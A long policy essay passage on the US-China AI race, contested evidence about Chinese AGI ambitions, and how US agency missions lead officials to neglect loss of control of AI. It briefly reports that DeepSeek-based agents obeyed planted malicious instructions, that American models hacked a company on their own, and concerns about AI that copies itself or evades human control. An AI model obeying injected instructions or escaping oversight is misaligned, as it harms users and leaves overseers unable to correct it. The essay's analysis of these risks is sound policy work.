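In January 2025, people cited DeepSeek as evidence that America was about to lose the AI race. That September, CAISI published its first evaluation of the company's models. According to the announcement by its parent agency, NIST, the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. That flaw would endanger users in any country, but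 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as a result in a contest, announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

### The disputes over chips and copying

How had DeepSeek done so well? Some Americans suspected cheating, either with chips or with American models.

DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American export controls. The United States banned H800 exports to China in October 2023. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not have bought legally. He offered no proof, and Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied with the export rules. The House committee's figure doesn't settle the dispute, because it refers to chips restricted by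 April 2025, many of which Chinese companies could have bought legally before the restrictions began. A company can also own far more chips than it uses in one training run, so a large stock would not show that DeepSeek had lied about V3.

The other suspicion was that DeepSeek had used distillation, training its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said within days of the crash that it had seen signs of this, and the House committee thought it highly likely. In a *Nature* article in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but conceded that V3's training data came from the web, where many pages contain text written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish deliberate distillation from training on such pages, because either could make a Chinese model sound like ChatGPT.

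The evidence about later models is better. Anthropic accused three companies of using fraudulent accounts, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, although DeepSeek was behind only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges. In *On Kimi K3*, a widely read commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that copying from Claude clearly helped Moonshot but was far from the only reason for the model's performance. One of his reasons is that Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. That is good evidence against a sudden trick, but weaker evidence against copying in general, since copying may have contributed to the trend all along.

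The lag between Chinese and American models is a fair measure of Chinese companies' own ability if they rely only a little on copying American outputs. If they rely on it heavily, they can follow closely but would struggle to overtake, and a short lag is weak evidence of who would lead if the leader stopped publishing. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they rely on it.

The belief that Chinese companies could build strong reasoning models soon after American ones has held up best among the first reactions of January 2025. Investors' fears for Nvidia proved wrong. The company was worth $4 trillion by July 2025, and American technology companies increased their spending on data centres. The $6 million figure was probably reported honestly, but it was much less significant than people thought. Dario Amodei, the head of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued at the time that V3 was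 about in line with the steady fall in training costs, and his view has held up better than Andreessen's.

### The contest in late 2026

Alarm was again followed by measurement with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Four days after the model's release, Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could narrow the American lead to weeks. Three days later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published joint tests of its hacking ability. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved turning known web browser flaws into attacks, Kimi K3 never took full control of a target, while the best American models did so in 20. The testers called these results preliminary because they had been able to run only a few tests.

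Kimi K3 came much closer on general benchmarks, where Raschka calculated that it trailed by 95 days at its release. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why the model was so much weaker at hacking. This is plausible, because a company that distills a model can learn only from the answers it can get, and American developers try to block requests for help with attacks.

CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well overall as an American model six months older, and about as well at hacking as one four months older. UK AISI also put it four months behind on short hacking tasks, but almost seven months behind in the simulated network. Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months, so Chinese models had been catching up. But the American models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some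 of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI has seen. UK AISI warns that open models may not repeat those jumps as quickly.

The gap may now be widening. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on China's "tech eclipse", describes how Washington and the American laboratories moved in November 2026 to cut off China's access to smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models, all at once. He thinks the American lead, now three to six months, could grow to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives the same upper figure. These forecasts call for caution, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at launch. But that model was finished before the new measures, so the first real evidence of their effect will come from the Chinese releases of 2027.

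Much then depends on Huawei. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users' questions is easier than training a new frontier model, which requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats whether that claim is technically plausible as an open question worth investigating. Even if the claim is true, a cluster of that size doesn't make up for a 25-fold difference in production.

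China has a clear advantage in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how China's huge expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Cheap power partly makes up for Huawei's chips being less efficient than Nvidia's, but it cannot replace chips that Huawei is unable to produce.

China is therefore close on published models, typically two to eight months behind. It is further behind on long, autonomous hacking tasks, very far behind in making AI chips, and ahead in electricity. On this evidence, the rivalry is real, and a government that ignored it would be negligent.

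Having a close rival gives officials a good reason to write about China, but it doesn't obviously explain why they write so little about losing control of AI. UK AISI used much the same measurements for a different purpose, treating the gap as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a dangerous capability without safeguards. Lutnick drew a message about national leadership from a wide gap, and Andreessen had drawn one from a narrow gap, so something other than the size of the gap must be helping to produce that framing.

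## What the United States believes China wants

How much Washington should worry about a close rival depends on what that rival would do if it caught up. American officials and commentators often treat three claims about China as one: that it wants to lead the world in AI, that it is racing to build AGI, and that it would use AGI to dominate other countries. Each claim needs its own evidence. A government can want to lead in AI the way China already leads in batteries, by making more and better products, without caring whether anyone builds AGI. It could also build AGI and use it mainly to run factories and hospitals.

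The claims also justify different policies. If China wants to lead in AI, the United States has reason to invest, compete for customers and prepare its armed forces. Only the prospect of Chinese domination could justify building a system that nobody is sure they can control, on the grounds that a Chinese one would be worse.

### Leading in AI by 2030

The official American assessment is that China wants to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. ODNI (2025) wrote that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to do this, and ODNI (2026) stated the aim without the qualifier. The 2025 edition was more specific about what China wants AI for: smart cities, mass surveillance, healthcare, scientific research and intelligent weapons. It also expected the Chinese armed forces to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and help attack networks. The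 American military has good reason to worry about several of these uses, but none of them requires AGI, which neither edition mentions in its passages on Chinese AI.

The agencies don't give a source for the 2030 date, but it matches a plan that China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017. DigiChina's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is a full English translation. The council wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also set targets for the size of the core AI industry for those years, of 150 billion, 400 billion and 1 trillion yuan.

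Chinese officials wrote about AI in 2017 much as American ones do now. They called it a new focus of international competition and wanted a "first-mover advantage", the phrase the American agencies used nine years later. They planned to share technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. They also acknowledged China's weaknesses, including in algorithms and high-end chips.

"Displace" is the American agencies' word, but it is a fair reading, because the United States would have to lose first place for China to take it. The claim that China wants to lead in AI is well supported, largely by its own government's publications. The 2017 plan is much weaker evidence that China wants anything more than that. It appeared five years before ChatGPT, and the strengths it claimed for China were in areas such as voice recognition, industrial robots and driverless vehicles.

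### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security, went much further in November 2024. In USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, the first of 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners wanted the government to have broad powers to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which gives an order priority over others.

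They defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition combines AGI with superintelligence, so it is hard to say when the project would have succeeded.

The supporting chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), contains plenty of evidence that China wants to lead. It reports rapid progress, heavy investment, and military interest in autonomous vehicles, decision-making and "cognitive warfare". But it calls China's results mixed and puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing capacity and AI models. None of these findings shows that China was trying to build AGI.

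The journalist Garrison Lovely made this objection in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of references to AGI in 793 pages, all of them in the sections recommending the programme. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely asked him for comment and got no reply. He also found technical mistakes, such as a description of OpenAI as "a closed model" when it is a company. These mistakes suggest that the commission's technical checking was poor, though they don't show that it was wrong about China.

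Lovely's rereading of the 2017 plan is less convincing. He valued the trillion-yuan target at about $190 billion in 2024 dollars and compared it with a market forecast of $155 billion for China's AI industry in 2030. He concluded that Beijing had ordinary industrial growth in mind rather than a technological revolution. However, he left out the State Council's much larger target of over 10 trillion yuan for related industries. Sales targets are also a poor guide to what kind of AI a government hopes to build. Lovely did not claim that China wasn't racing, only that the commission had not shown that it was.

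The commission may have had better evidence than it published. It received classified briefings and can put findings in a classified annex. But the briefing topics it listed as examples, such as Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese overhead surveillance, don't include AI. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, gave Axios (2025) a different justification. He said AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States needed to get there first. His description covers the whole industry, in which American companies were spending by far the most.

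### What Chinese plans ask for

A later paper from the commission's own staff, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), describes a rather different China. It says the leading American laboratories are betting on ever larger models, while China has organised itself around open models and rapid adoption. The State Council's "AI+ Initiative" of August 2025 made adoption the central aim of Chinese AI policy, with targets for science, industry, public services and government. Beijing wants the productivity gains because growth is slowing and the population is ageing. Local governments have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and Beijing subsidises access to existing models.

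According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, comes closer by committing the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a much weaker commitment than racing to acquire it.

Even that phrase may describe a more modest goal than it seems to. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can be translated as either "general AI" or "AGI". Luong explains that in Chinese government documents it usually means AI with broad uses, such as raising output in many kinds of factory, and does not imply that the system matches a human mind. An American official who reads "AGI" in a translation may therefore see a goal that the Chinese author did not intend. But a ministry could also pursue AGI under the same name without foreign readers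 noticing.

Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, mostly in the data centres that large models need, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate puts Chinese investment at $98 billion, still less than a third of the four American companies' total. The largest American training run that Luong lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, according to Transformer, which considers such pooling necessary for any serious state project to build AGI at scale.

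In the Brookings discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, says the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they think AI will transform the economy but are not preoccupied with matching the human mind. David Edelman, a former White House official, largely agrees, but he thinks China also has a real political and economic drive to race. He says racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, where he sees it more as a way to justify policies after the fact. The two views are compatible if China is racing to adopt AI.

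The physicist Steve Hsu has long warned that Chinese science would overtake the West. Yet after meeting investors, researchers and officials in China in 2024, he reported no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in starting one, according to a summary by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that Lovely reprinted. The people Hsu met expected to let the Americans take the risks, then copy whatever worked and make it more cheaply. These private conversations took place before DeepSeek's success in January 2025, so they may no longer be a good guide.

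### The companies that do want AGI

The best evidence for a Chinese race to AGI comes from companies. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba and Meta among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence.

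Transformer plays down Chinese companies' AGI ambitions because the companies have so much less money. Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But funding is better evidence of a company's chances than of its aims. In the United States, too, companies were the first to make AGI their goal. If their ambitions are enough to put the United States in a race to AGI, then Alibaba's and DeepSeek's ambitions put China in it as well, though with less money.

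Founders have other reasons to talk about AGI, since it helps them attract investors and engineers. They also disagree about what it is. Several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body that can act on the physical world, and they doubt that enlarging language models alone will produce it. There is evidence that some Chinese companies are racing to build AGI, but it does not show that the Chinese state has joined them.

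### What Chinese officials worry about

Chinese officials have shown some concern about AI's dangers, which suggests that China is not determined to reach AGI at any cost. In 2017 the State Council warned that AI could disrupt employment, privacy and social stability, and it wanted a system for assessing and controlling AI's risks by 2025. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership resolved to set up oversight systems to ensure that AI is safe. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the clearest sign yet that such concerns had reached the top of the Party.

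Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground more systematically. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They left out international declarations to see how each country set its priorities at home. Researchers fluent in both languages went through the texts line by line and tagged 430 passages by risk or remedy. They graded the overlap between the two countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

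The American and Chinese documents overlapped strongly on making AI reliable and on telling users how it works. They overlapped moderately on bias, cybersecurity, unexplained model behaviour and dangerous capabilities, and weakly on privacy. Some large differences remained in the areas of moderate overlap. American officials worried that AI might help someone make a chemical weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals, but classed these as illegal content, together with gambling and pornography. There was some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades human control, but far more discussion of it in the American documents.

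Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so some of the common ground has probably gone. The study also provides little evidence about whether either country is racing. Armed forces want reliable AI as much as regulators do, and the country whose documents said more about loss of control was also spending the most on AGI. Siddiqui and colleagues do show that Chinese institutions recognise many of the same dangers. That makes it less likely that Beijing would ignore every risk to get ahead, although recognising a danger in a document doesn't mean slowing down because of it.

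### What China would do with AGI

American intelligence leaders describe China's wider ambitions in fairly conventional terms. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told the House intelligence committee that China wants more power to strengthen its position in Asia, gain influence worldwide and fend off threats to its interests. She said China wants to be able to seize Taiwan by force but probably prefers to win it without fighting. The USCC went further in 2024, writing that China seeks to replace the United States as the leading global power. Either ambition gives Taiwan and Washington reason for concern. But a leading power still faces strong rivals, as the United States does now, while a country with a decisive strategic advantage could impose its will on all of them.

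Amadori and colleagues explain that AGI could give a country that kind of power only if self-improving AI made the country's lead permanent and produced weapons that could disarm even a nuclear power. The government would also have to use those weapons, or threaten to, and keep the AI under control the whole time.

A Chinese government that had lost control of its AI could not use it to dominate anyone. Anyone who fears Chinese domination more than loss of control is therefore assuming that Chinese engineers will work out how to control advanced AI, which American engineers have not yet done.

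Most of these conditions concern the technology, and only the decision to use the weapons concerns intention. Amadori and colleagues quote only American proposals for exploiting such a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that once an American victory was certain, Washington should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepted limits on the technology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei hoped that democracies could turn their lead into a "durable advantage". Chinese strategists may have similar ideas that they don't publish.

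In the essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is already racing the United States for this prize. He accepts that AI might one day allow a leader to make its advantage permanent. But he finds the claim about China poorly supported, and he thinks it is dangerous because believing it could lead a government to start such a race. An article in Transformer makes the same case, but Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind it, so the two sources are not independent.

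Alibaba and DeepSeek say they want to build AGI, so "fiction" is too strong a word for that part of the story. It fits the claim about domination better, because nobody has published good evidence that Chinese leaders plan to use AGI to subdue the rest of the world. They might still do so if they had the chance, and it would be rash to rely on their restraint, but that is a judgement about how governments behave when nothing can stop them, and it would apply to other governments too.

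### Why intentions are hard to infer

CAISI can download a Chinese model and measure what it does, but no equivalent test exists for what Chinese leaders want. Most of the indirect evidence has more than one explanation.

China's low spending on giant models might show that Beijing prefers to spread AI through the economy, or only that American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the chips they would need for anything else. Luong rightly treats this as an open question, since spending under export controls doesn't show what China would choose without them. The evidence for a preference would be stronger if China could get all the chips it wanted and still chose to put most of them to work in factories.

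Public statements are weak evidence of China's intentions because they are easy to make. President Xi has called for more dialogue and cooperation on AI. He risks nothing by doing so, and Washington looks unreasonable if it refuses. A founder in Hangzhou, a general and an economic planner in Beijing may also want different things from the same model, so the United States has more than one set of intentions to discover.

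Secrecy makes China's intentions even harder to judge. In May 2025 Kuiken said of China's AI, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", and advised Americans to assume so at all times (The Washington Times, 2025). This is sensible caution about capabilities, since companies in both countries keep unreleased models. But when the same assumption is used to judge intentions, no evidence could disprove it, because high spending would be taken as proof that China is racing and low spending as proof that it is hiding the race.

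Intentions can also change much faster than a country can build chip factories. Chinese leaders who compare AI to the steam engine today could decide next year that it is more like the atomic bomb. A large state project would then leave signs outsiders could look for, such as chips moving from many companies to a few sites and data centres far bigger than today's.

But China may not need such a project. Its companies' published models trail the best American models by roughly two to eight months. If that gap holds, the Chinese government could have AGI within a year of the United States without ever making it a goal, just by letting its companies continue their work.

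## How agency missions decide what counts as a threat

An official whose job is to study foreign rivals will write mostly about foreign rivals, whatever they think of AI. If enough of the people who write security documents have jobs like that, the documents could present AI as a race even if nobody had considered and dismissed the danger of losing control of it. The Annual Threat Assessment is a good place to test this explanation because anyone can compare the finished document with the law that requires it.

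### From the law to the finished page

Congress made the assessment a legal duty in section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, which requires the director of national intelligence to send four congressional committees a yearly report on "worldwide threats to the national security of the United States". The report must be unclassified, but it may include a classified annex to protect secret sources and methods. Congress did not define "threat", limit the period the report covers or choose its headings.

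In the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, U.S. intelligence agencies set out to cover the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year". Gabbard (2026) told senators in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* that the agencies took the order of subjects from the president's National Security Strategy, so they began with the homeland and then turned to the rest of the world. Five years earlier, under President Biden, the agencies had put China, Russia, Iran and North Korea first, followed by transnational issues and conflicts.

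If an American company lost control of a model it had trained, with no foreigner involved, an analyst would struggle to find a place for the event in the 2026 edition. The homeland chapter covers drug gangs, migration, terrorism, missiles and the Arctic. The cyber pages cover hackers who work for foreign states, for money or for a cause, so the incidents in which American models hacked a company on their own would not belong there. The regional pages are about foreign countries. That leaves the page on AI, but the agencies open its chapter with the "leadership competition" between technology powers.

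The uncertain date of a loss of control over AI is less of an obstacle to treating it as a threat than it seems. The agencies forecast that the number of missiles able to strike the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they warn about a codebreaking quantum computer while admitting that its timing is unclear. They make these exceptions where early attention "may help head off greater threats in the future", which is also the usual argument for working on loss of control now. Unlike with loss of control, though, an analyst can name foreign governments that might use the missiles or the quantum computer.

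A longer horizon does seem to help. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the annual assessment, also used to publish a report every four years that looked about two decades ahead. The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, listed "runaway AI" among the man-made dangers that could damage life on a global scale. Gabbard's office announced in 2025 that it would close the group that wrote these reports.

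### Threats and risks

Security analysts usually judge a threat by what an actor wants to do and is able to do. The agencies describe their own warning work in these terms, as spotting changes in "adversary intent and capabilities". Engineers and insurers judge a risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. As rough formulas:

threat = intent × capability

risk = likelihood × consequence

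The two formulas can give opposite answers about the same event. Multiplying capability by intent gives an accident a threat of zero, however powerful the machine, because nobody intends it. But if an accident has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, multiplying likelihood by consequence gives an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, which most governments would consider a serious risk. The likelihood is hard to estimate, though, for an event that has never happened.

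Governments assign hostile threats and safety hazards to different agencies. The CIA and the NSA look for hostile actors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards, without having to show that anyone intends harm. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with the government's treatment of AI, whose makers largely police themselves.

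Congress also requires the intelligence director to assess risk, in the section of the U.S. Code just before the one on threats. Every four years the director must identify sources of "technological risk", along with strategic and financial ones, and analyse what might affect the agencies' performance over ten years. In that context, the risks appear to be mainly to the agencies' own work.

Gabbard described loss of control as a threat when she told senators that people must stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Her wording puts the machine itself in the place of the hostile actor. She then moved on to AI's use in weapons and targeting without explaining what such a machine might do, but her wording suggests that an agency can broaden its language of threats when its leaders want it to.

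Legal limits on spying at home are less flexible. American law defines foreign intelligence mainly as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and people. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA any "internal security functions". Executive Order 12333, from 1981, restricts what the agencies may collect about "United States persons", which includes most companies incorporated in the country. Anthropic therefore has protections that DeepSeek lacks, which may make it easier for an American analyst to obtain the Chinese company's secrets than Anthropic's.

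These limits are a good reason for the agencies to know less about hazards inside American laboratories. But the rules let agencies use public information and information that a company agrees to share, so the limits are a poor reason for writing so little about what the laboratories themselves disclose.

### An agency's essence and its budget

The political scientists Graham Allison and Morton Halperin gave the classic account of why officials in different agencies see the same problem differently. *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972) explains a government's actions largely as the outcome of bargaining between officials in different posts, rather than as the choices of a single person with a single set of aims. Each official sees a different "face" of an issue, depending on what his or her organisation could gain or lose, and established procedures settle who takes part in the decision. Organisations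 with expensive equipment, such as the armed services, worry most about their budgets, while cheaper ones, such as the diplomatic service, worry most about their influence.

Halperin later used "essence" to mean the dominant group's view of what its agency should do. U.S. Air Force leaders in the 1950s saw flying bombers as their essence, and many were slow to welcome missiles, which needed no pilot. In Halperin's account, agencies fight for work close to their essence and tend to neglect other work, even when ordered to do it.

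Stealing secrets from a Chinese laboratory is close to an intelligence agency's core mission. Few intelligence analysts are trained to judge whether American engineers understand their own model, and that work is far from the agency's mission. On this theory, the agencies would write confidently and at length about Chinese ambitions but only briefly and vaguely about controlling AI, even if their leaders thought both important.

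Budgeting also encourages agencies to treat AI as a race. The Department of the Air Force (2026) opens its AI strategy with adversaries who are investing heavily to erode the American advantage, and its secretary, Troy Meink, concludes that "we must accelerate". The department's data and AI office will gather requirements for shared AI systems and steer them through budgeting and purchasing. Fear of falling behind thus leads the department to plan purchases, including computing capacity, software and training.

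The same strategy treats caution mainly as a source of delay. The department's AI board will move "from a posture of risk management to a mandate of aggressive barrier removal". Testers are to gather enough evidence for a quick decision instead of working through "an exhaustive checklist that delays deployment". If local staff cannot remove an obstacle, they can take it to a Pentagon board that can waive any requirement not in a statute. The department still wants continuous safety tests, scaled to the risk of each mission. But an officer who delays a system will find it hard to get credit for any accident the delay prevented.

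Some hazards also help justify budgets. Governments pay for vaccines against engineered diseases, and the Action Plan's proposed DARPA programme would pay for research on controlling AI. A danger seems more likely to get funding when there is something to buy to address it. The obvious remedies for loss of control include building more slowly, which would reduce an agency's capability and bring it no new programme. However, we can't tell from the strategy whether the desire for money or the belief in the threat came first. Air Force leaders may want money because they sincerely believe that China is catching up, which is true on many measures.

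### The office that had hazards as its mission

In November 2023, the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction to focus on AI's hazards (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute was part of NIST, an agency that writes technical standards, and it depended on companies agreeing to let it test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024.

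The institute's position weakened within weeks of President Trump's return to office. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". According to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), the institute's staff were not invited to the summit, and the administration soon included the institute in its mass firings of recent hires.

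In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI and would continue safety testing. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* included a statement welcoming the survival of the "core mission under a new name".

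The Commerce Department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and to look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI. The centre kept testing for misuse, because that resembles ordinary security work, but dropped the autonomy tests of 2024. Favouring demonstrable risks also means giving less weight to loss of control, because nobody can demonstrate a severe case until it happens.

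The centre's position briefly improved after Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from trying to beat China by innovating without guardrails.

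A month later President Trump gave an important part of the testing to other agencies. His June order told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop secret tests of how well advanced models can hack. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. At about the same time, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. The pause came amid a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. This part of the story looks most like Allison and Halperin's bargaining. The NSA could claim hacking as its speciality, and CAISI had few allies with comparable power.

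Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, defended CAISI in Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which asked the White House to let the centre keep working and, where possible, publishing. He argued that open findings help researchers and companies, and praised the centre for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones, as part of the "fight to maintain American leadership in AI". Budd evidently thought the centre's usefulness in the race would help persuade the White House. The pause wasn't complete, since CAISI and its British counterpart published their tests of Kimi K3 in July. That one exception proves little, though, especially as the British may have wanted to publish.

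The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. By October the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre.

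ABC News puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and attention. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that by September the White House had not released the testing framework it finalised in August, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

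### What missions cannot explain

Defence organisations can take a hazard seriously when they are responsible for it. The American armed forces use the term nuclear surety for the work of keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. The rules forbid anyone to be alone with a weapon and require designers to keep the chance of a nuclear explosion in certain accidents below one in a million. In 2007 an Air Force crew flew six missiles across the country without knowing they carried nuclear warheads. After this and another blunder, Robert Gates, the defence secretary, removed the Air Force's civilian and military heads.

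Those careers ended without any enemy being involved. The Air Force had custody of the weapons, so it had to treat accidents as its own responsibility. Private companies, by contrast, build the most capable AI models. The Pentagon's share of the responsibility is growing because it agreed in May 2026 to put models from eight companies on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). But the Air Force's AI strategy contains nothing on nuclear surety or any similar regime for AI.

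Presidents can also give agencies new missions. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum told the NSA to develop classified tests of whether AI models could worsen cyberattacks, and the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers. Both tasks concerned hazards in American models and were close to what each agency already did, while the tests for autonomy went to the civilian AI Safety Institute. When the institute's list no longer included those tests, no security agency had been doing similar work that could replace them. Leodex's *Trump signs executive order to accelerate AI in military and intelligence* reports that a June 2026 directive rescinded the whole memorandum.

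In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal task force on AI (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Despite the legal limits on spying at home, the job puts an intelligence chief in charge of what DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) calls broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

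Even the threat assessment can include dangers that have no enemy behind them. In 2021 the agencies covered pandemics and climate change as transnational issues. The 2026 edition has no heading for either, but it has one for migration, although the agencies write that most migration is economic. People migrating for work have no hostile intent. Migration appears near the front because the president made the border a priority.

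In 1972 the political scientist Stephen Krasner objected to Allison's work, arguing that presidents choose most of the important officials and decide which of them to listen to, so blaming the bureaucracy lets presidents escape responsibility for their own choices. The history of the AI Safety Institute supports him, since presidents and their appointees decided to create it, rename it and move its staff. An agency's mission can explain why it doesn't write about loss of control on its own initiative, but not why neither president ordered the agencies to do so.

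## Habits of judging rivals

An agency's mission determines what its officials study, but they still have to interpret what they find. A satellite image can show the size of a Chinese data centre but not its intended use. Many political scientists and psychologists think people tend to make alarming guesses about a rival when such information is missing. Describing a foreign danger as greater than the available evidence supports is called threat inflation. Some of it is deliberate, but people can also do it without noticing.

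### When caution looks like aggression

The intelligence agencies expect better American satellites to create a security dilemma. The American political scientist Robert Jervis explained how this can make enemies of two countries that both want only to be safe. No world government protects states from their neighbours, so a state arms itself. The neighbours can see the weapons but not the motive, so they arm too, and the first state takes this as confirmation of its fears. Jervis called this the spiral model. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that the spiral has a rational foundation, so it can start even when nobody is greedy or foolish.

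In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. With AI, the two kinds of preparation are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner patch them or break into someone else's systems, and the data centre running it looks the same from above either way.

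It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers well enough to threaten a nuclear deterrent. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat efforts to find them. They warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

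States also arm for reasons of their own. Kroenig (2022) asks in *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* whether there is evidence that the nuclear build-ups of the United States, Russia and China follow a cycle of action and reaction. The same question applies to AI. American chip controls may have made Beijing more determined to build its own chips, but China announced in 2017, years before those controls, that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

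### Seven biases that favour hawks

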